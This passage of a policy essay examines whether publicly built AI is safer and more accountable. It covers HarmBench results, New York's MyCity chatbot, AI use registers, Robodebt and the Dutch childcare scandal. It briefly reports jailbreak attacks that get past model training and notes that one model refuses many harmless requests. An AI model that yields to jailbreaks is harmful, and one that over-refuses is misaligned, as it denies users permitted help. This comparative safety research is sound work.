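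### Whether public models are safer

If public direction made models safer in general, public models should do well on standard safety tests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran the first version of Apertus and many other models through HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, such as help with a cyberattack, so lower scores are better. Some of the requests use tricks, known as jailbreaks, to get past the model's training.

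| Model | Builder | All requests (%) | Plain requests only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM, 22 billion parameters | European research consortium | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Alibaba | 10.6 | 13.1 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | Ai2, an American non-profit | 22.5 | 9.7 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | Swiss public institutions | 31.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Meta | 38.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Google | 49.4 | 29.1 |

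The two models with the most public backing scored far apart, and Alibaba's model beat Apertus on the full test. Apertus did much better on plain requests than on jailbreaks because its team chose not to work on jailbreaks. The team argued that whoever runs the model should add outside filters, since anyone can download an open model and train its safeguards away. That is a reasonable choice for researchers, but a city that installs Apertus without such filters would be less protected than it might expect from a model with a charter.

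Apertus did worse on other tests. It scored below all three company models in the table on BBQ, which looks for social stereotypes in answers, and on ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can recognise veiled insults. Its weaker general ability may explain part of this, since spotting a veiled insult takes some understanding. A low HarmBench score also proves little by itself, because a model can get one by refusing too much, and the later Apertus 1.5 refuses many harmless requests.

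There is no good evidence that public models are safer than private ones. They are directed differently, most visibly in the data they leave out and, in China, in the subjects that all public chatbots must avoid. The comparisons in the table also can't isolate the effect of the Swiss Charter, because the models differ in size, data and training as well as in values.

A fairer test would train the same model twice, once with the Charter's scores and once with ordinary ones, and ask Swiss residents to compare the answers without knowing which was which. It should include questions where two articles conflict, which the survey did not cover. Outsiders could run this test without the Apertus team's help, because the weights, training code and example conversations are public. They could not run it on Claude or ChatGPT, whose makers publish principles for their models but not what is needed to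 repeat the training.

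## Does public direction make AI more accountable?

Someone who loses money because of a bad answer needs more than a published charter describing how the model should behave. Accountability means that someone has to explain what a system did, and that other people can check the explanation and make whoever is responsible correct the harm or pay for it. In practice this takes four powers: to inspect the records, data and tests that show how a system behaves; to contest a decision and have somebody with authority review it; to switch the system off; and to obtain a remedy, meaning a correction, a refund or compensation.

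A person can have one of these powers without the others. A family might win its appeal against a refused childcare subsidy while the same software keeps refusing other families, and a government might switch off the software without repaying anyone. Supporters of public AI expect it to do better on all four, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. The record so far suggests that accountability depends less on who builds the system than on what the body using it has to disclose and whether an outsider can force that body to act.

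### New York's chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website in autumn 2023. The city ran the chatbot on Microsoft's AI service and promised answers drawn from more than 2,000 of its own web pages. In March 2024 two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, found that it was telling businesses to break the law. It said employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers.

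Mayor Eric Adams kept New York City's malfunctioning AI chatbot online. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), the city added a warning not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked whether it could be used for professional business advice, the chatbot said yes.

New York City's separately elected comptroller examined the chatbot next. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes auditors asking the chatbot about business waste and being told it had no information, then asking again and getting a detailed answer. Small changes in wording or capitalization also changed the result, which is hard on people who write English as a second language. The chatbot failed to answer 23 of the 48 questions that the technology office agreed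 it should have answered.

The office replied that the chatbot was more than 95 percent accurate and that only about 2.25 percent of responses drew negative feedback. The auditors recalculated accuracy for August 2025 using the number of questions people had asked, and got between 84.8 and 92.7 percent. They also found that 50 of the 70 people who had rated an answer, or 71 percent, were unhappy with it. Fifty complaints among some 2,200 questions come to about 2.3 percent, so the office had apparently counted everyone who stayed silent as satisfied. The auditors' 71 percent is also a poor measure of accuracy, since annoyed people are more likely to rate an answer. Both sides needed a set of test questions with answers checked by a lawyer, and neither had one.

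The office disagreed with all seven of the auditors' recommendations, and the auditors could not compel it to accept them. The auditors also found that the office had paid one contractor $2.5 million for planning MyCity but could not show that the contractor had delivered the detailed plans and cost estimates in its contracts. The whole MyCity project involved about 50 vendors and had cost more than $100 million.

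Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026 facing a $12 billion budget gap, ended the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted on its page that the "beta test has ended".

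This partly supports the democratic case for public AI, because reporters exposed the problem and an elected official fixed it. But the fix took 22 months and might have taken much longer if Adams had won another term or the budget had balanced. Nobody seems to know how many business owners followed the bad advice, and The Markup reports no compensation for any of them.

The city's wider controls had gaps too. In a follow-up audit, the state's auditor found that the technology office had only partly carried out each of the three AI recommendations it received in 2023. The office still had no finished requirements for approving AI tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive. In October 2026 the Mamdani administration proposed a rule for companies' customer service chatbots, including a standard for answer quality that the city's own chatbot would have struggled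 to meet. According to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, businesses would have to say when they use a chatbot, offer customers a person instead, and avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect answers.

### One wrong answer on two models

Suppose a tenant asks a city chatbot whether a landlord may reject her for having a housing voucher, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. She gives up on the apartment and rents another for $200 a month more, so she pays an extra $2,400 over a year.

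In the first case, the city runs the chatbot on a model it rents from a company. The city's log should show her question, the pages the search software found, the instructions the city gave the model and the answer. If the log shows that the software found an outdated page, the fault lies with the city. If the software found the right page but the model misread it, the city can repeat the question to see how often that happens, but only the company can examine the model's training. The company may also have replaced that version since.

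The city can correct the page, change the model's instructions or block the subject. The company has to improve the model only if its contract requires it to, although it may want to anyway. If the tenant sues, the obvious defendant is the city, because it gave her the answer and she has no contract with the company.

The city could instead run its own copy of a public model such as Apertus, whose weights and training recipe anyone can download. The log would be the same, but the city could keep the exact version that gave the answer, and the tenant's own expert could run it and search the training data for false statements about vouchers. Finding some might suggest a cause but would not prove it, because nobody can yet reliably trace one sentence back through 70 billion parameters.

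The city also has to do more of the repair work. The Swiss universities that trained Apertus have no obligation to an American city, so the city would need engineers who could retrain the model. The tenant could still sue the city, but she would be unlikely to recover anything from the universities, because the licence disclaims liability.

Suing a city is hard whichever model it uses. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave wrong information on bereavement fares, and it rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Kevin Kim, the New York official whose department offered the MyCity chatbot, alluded to the case at a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government." Kim was talking about losing the public's trust, but his remark is also partly true in law. In a 2009 case about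 a childcare provider that a city agency had wrongly kept on its register, New York's highest court held that the city was liable only if it owed the injured person a special duty beyond its duty to the public. A tenant who had clicked past a warning not to rely on the chatbot would struggle to prove such a duty.

European law is tougher on commercial suppliers. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable without being at fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so a tenant whose only loss was overpaid rent could not use it. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, which would probably protect a university that gives its model away. So with a publicly built model, the tenant would have better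 evidence but perhaps one fewer party to sue.

### The five routes compared

The table rates each way of getting public-mission AI built, with the reason for each rating.

| Route | Inspect | Contest | Stop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from frontier firms | Partial: US rules let agencies ask for test results and hidden instructions, but tell them to avoid demanding weights | Up to the agency, because it makes the decision | Strong: GSA's final clause lets an agency suspend the AI at any time | Partial: a supplier in breach may owe up to 25 percent of the order, but to the agency and not the citizen |
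| Share public compute | Good: NAIRR teams must publish their results | Rarely arises, because NAIRR mostly pays for research and teaching | Weak: computing time ends after a year, but a published model stays in circulation | Weak: people who use the results have no contract with the researchers |
| Pair national laboratories with firms | Weak: the partners can keep joint results confidential for up to five years | Rarely arises, because most Genesis projects are in science and engineering | Good: the Department of Energy can drop a small project after its first phase | Unclear: outsiders may not see the contracts that say who pays for harm |
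| Build public models | Strong for Apertus, which publishes its weights, code and data recipe | Up to the agency that runs the model | Partial: an agency can switch off its copy, but nobody can recall the downloads | Weak: free licences usually disclaim liability |
| Pay for results | Up to the contract, which can require the winner to publish its data | Up to the clinic or agency that uses the product, because the sponsor pays for totals and not single cases | Partial: a sponsor can refuse to pay for failure, but cannot withdraw once a company meets the terms | Weak: the sponsor keeps its money if the product fails, but an injured patient still has to sue |

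Who builds an AI system makes little difference to whether people can contest its decisions, because builders rarely deal with the people it affects. A benefits agency can run a good or bad appeals process whether it rents a model or trains its own. The builder matters more for inspection, because publicly built models are easier to inspect if their makers publish enough about them.

Public backing doesn't guarantee accountability. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed developers from 14 open language model projects and concluded that openness varies with how each project organises its data, software, testing and computing. One of the more open examples they cite is BLOOM, which more than 1,000 contributors developed with subsidised time on a French public supercomputer. They also cite research showing that 1 percent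 of the models on Hugging Face account for 99 percent of downloads, so a public body could publish everything about a model without anyone examining it.

### Lists of what governments use

People can contest an AI system's part in a decision only if they know it was used. Several governments therefore publish registers of the AI they use. In Britain, public bodies fill in a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), to explain what a tool does, how it works and how people oversee it. Central government departments have had to use the template since 2024. There were 59 ATRS records in May 2025, according to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by spring 2026, according to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*.

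That is rapid growth from a low base, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate from it. The minister Ian Murray, asked how many AI tools were in use across central government, said that no single reporting system counts them all (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026)). The government met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, every tool its departments had identified by March 2025. The target excluded the departments' associated public bodies and any tool a department had failed to identify.

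The British requirement is a policy, not a law. Murray said the government enforces it by making teams commit to publishing a record before it approves their spending. A team could still fail to publish after committing, and one that builds something with its existing budget might never need the approval. Suppliers must provide enough information for the record, with exemptions for commercially sensitive details (Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025)).

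U.S. law requires federal agencies to list their AI uses every year. For 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69 percent more than the year before. Some of that growth came from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it started including research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The list leaves out the Pentagon and parts of the intelligence services.

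The inventory's most important entries are the "high-impact" uses, where AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. A 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, requires agencies to manage the risks of these uses, and the inventory must include details such as testing, monitoring and how people can appeal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses and found that more than 85 percent of those in operation lacked some required information. This doesn't prove that the systems are unsafe, since agencies may have safeguards they didn't record, but it can make it harder for someone such as a veteran to find out how to appeal a decision.

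Agencies can also avoid the "high-impact" label. They decided that 110 uses the rules presume to be high-impact were not, often because AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings found 32 uses that dropped out of the riskier category between 2024 and 2025, nine of them in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that the definition is extremely narrow. Nearly every agency could say that a human makes the final decision, even if that human almost always agrees with the software.

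Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make their high-impact AI uses compliant or stop them. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had complied, others had reclassified their systems or were still finishing the work, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

Auditors have found gaps in agencies' lists of their AI uses. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. At the Internal Revenue Service, the Government Accountability Office counted 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The public could therefore see fewer than half of the AI uses at an agency that deals with almost every household.

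Many agencies also depend on contractors for information about their AI systems. Contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed uses for which Brookings could tell who did the work. If the contract doesn't require the supplier to hand over its test results, the agency may have nothing to publish.

### When the state ran the system

The strongest evidence against trusting public control comes from two systems that governments ran themselves. Both did great harm without involving a frontier firm or a language model.

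Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. It divided a person's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, by 26 to get a fortnightly average, then compared that average with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency. The agency issued a debt to anyone who could not disprove the difference.

Suppose somebody earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The scheme would average the earnings over the whole year and treat the person as having earned A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the person would appear to owe A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, despite owing nothing.

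In late 2016, people who received these notices started comparing them online and talking to journalists. Some also appealed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings, which stayed unpublished and were not binding in other cases, so it could lose individual cases and continue the scheme. The scheme ended only after Victoria Legal Aid took Deanna Amato's case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful.

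By then the Australian government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 430,000 people. It agreed to refund what it had collected, then to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had doubted as early as 2014 that the method was legal. Ministers and officials already had this information in their own files, so they did not need better access to the system.

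The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit cheats. Parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check, and one factor was whether the applicant was Dutch. Officials who received a flagged case were given no reason for its score, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*.

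Parents could appeal, but this did little good because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule that they lost the whole benefit for a small mistake. The lawyer Eva González Pérez, who represented some of the parents, kept pressing their cases, and the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL then uncovered more, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later. The prime minister's party won the election two months after that, and he stayed in office.

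In both countries the state owned the system and could have examined or stopped it at any time. Outsiders exposed the harm, and they needed legal aid, an independent ombudsman, a free press and a parliament that could demand answers. A register might have helped in Australia, because any welfare lawyer who read "annual income divided by 26" would have seen the flaw. But Australia's newer disclosure rules have worked poorly. Government bodies have had to publish a statement about their use of AI since February 2025, and ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of these statements are hard to find or contain little useful information.

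### Voters, owners and private inspectors

Supporters of public ownership can fairly reply that these scandals ended in inquiries and large payments. A private company might have gone bankrupt or settled in secret, while a state can raise the money. Governments also have duties that companies mostly don't, such as answering freedom of information requests.

Elections are a blunt way to hold a government to account because a voter gets one vote on taxes, schools, defence and a chatbot together. The people harmed by a benefits system are also usually a small and unpopular minority. Foundations that pay for AI in poorer countries don't face elections at all.

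Public direction also raises fears of political control. China's government decides which opinions a model treats as neutral, and a government that answers to voters can do the same. Sitaraman and Parek describe four models of public AI, one of which they call "state-corporate fusion", and say that each has trade-offs involving competition, security and dependence on companies.

Some governments are moving towards part-ownership of AI companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, and that India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, which has received public support. Kalash sees some merit in the idea, because citizens would share the profits and companies would gain legitimacy. But part-ownership risks a conflict of interest. If a government owned 5 percent of a company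 worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion on paper, and officials would know that when they considered the rule.

Kalash's solution is a passive stake held by a separate public fund, with little or no voting power and no say over what the models produce. The company would get no protection from competition or liability law. This would make political interference harder while still letting the treasury benefit when the company did well. But a passive shareholder gains none of the four powers, so it can't inspect a model, reverse a decision, switch anything off or compensate a tenant. Kalash also suggests asking companies that receive public support to keep critical public services running and to place safety documents with a third party. Those terms would help more, and a government can write them into a contract without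 owning any shares.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers inspection by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. AI developers could choose to join. An inspecting body would certify that a developer meets a higher standard of care, and in return the law would protect the developer from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse its models. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants several bodies to compete so that people can find out which methods work. They would examine the whole company, including its internal practices, because models change too often to certify one at a time.

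Ball's certification proposal could greatly improve inspection, since specialists with regular access would see more than an auditor who has to spend six months asking for documents, as New York's did. But it would weaken remedies, because someone harmed by a fraudster using a certified model could lose the chance to sue the model's developer. Certifiers that compete for developers' business may also be tempted to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were with mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball anticipates this problem and proposes safeguards against it.

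The proposal deals mainly with the most serious harms, such as cyberattacks, fraud and physical injury. It would not have helped the Australians with false debts or the Dutch parents, because they needed somebody to check the government.
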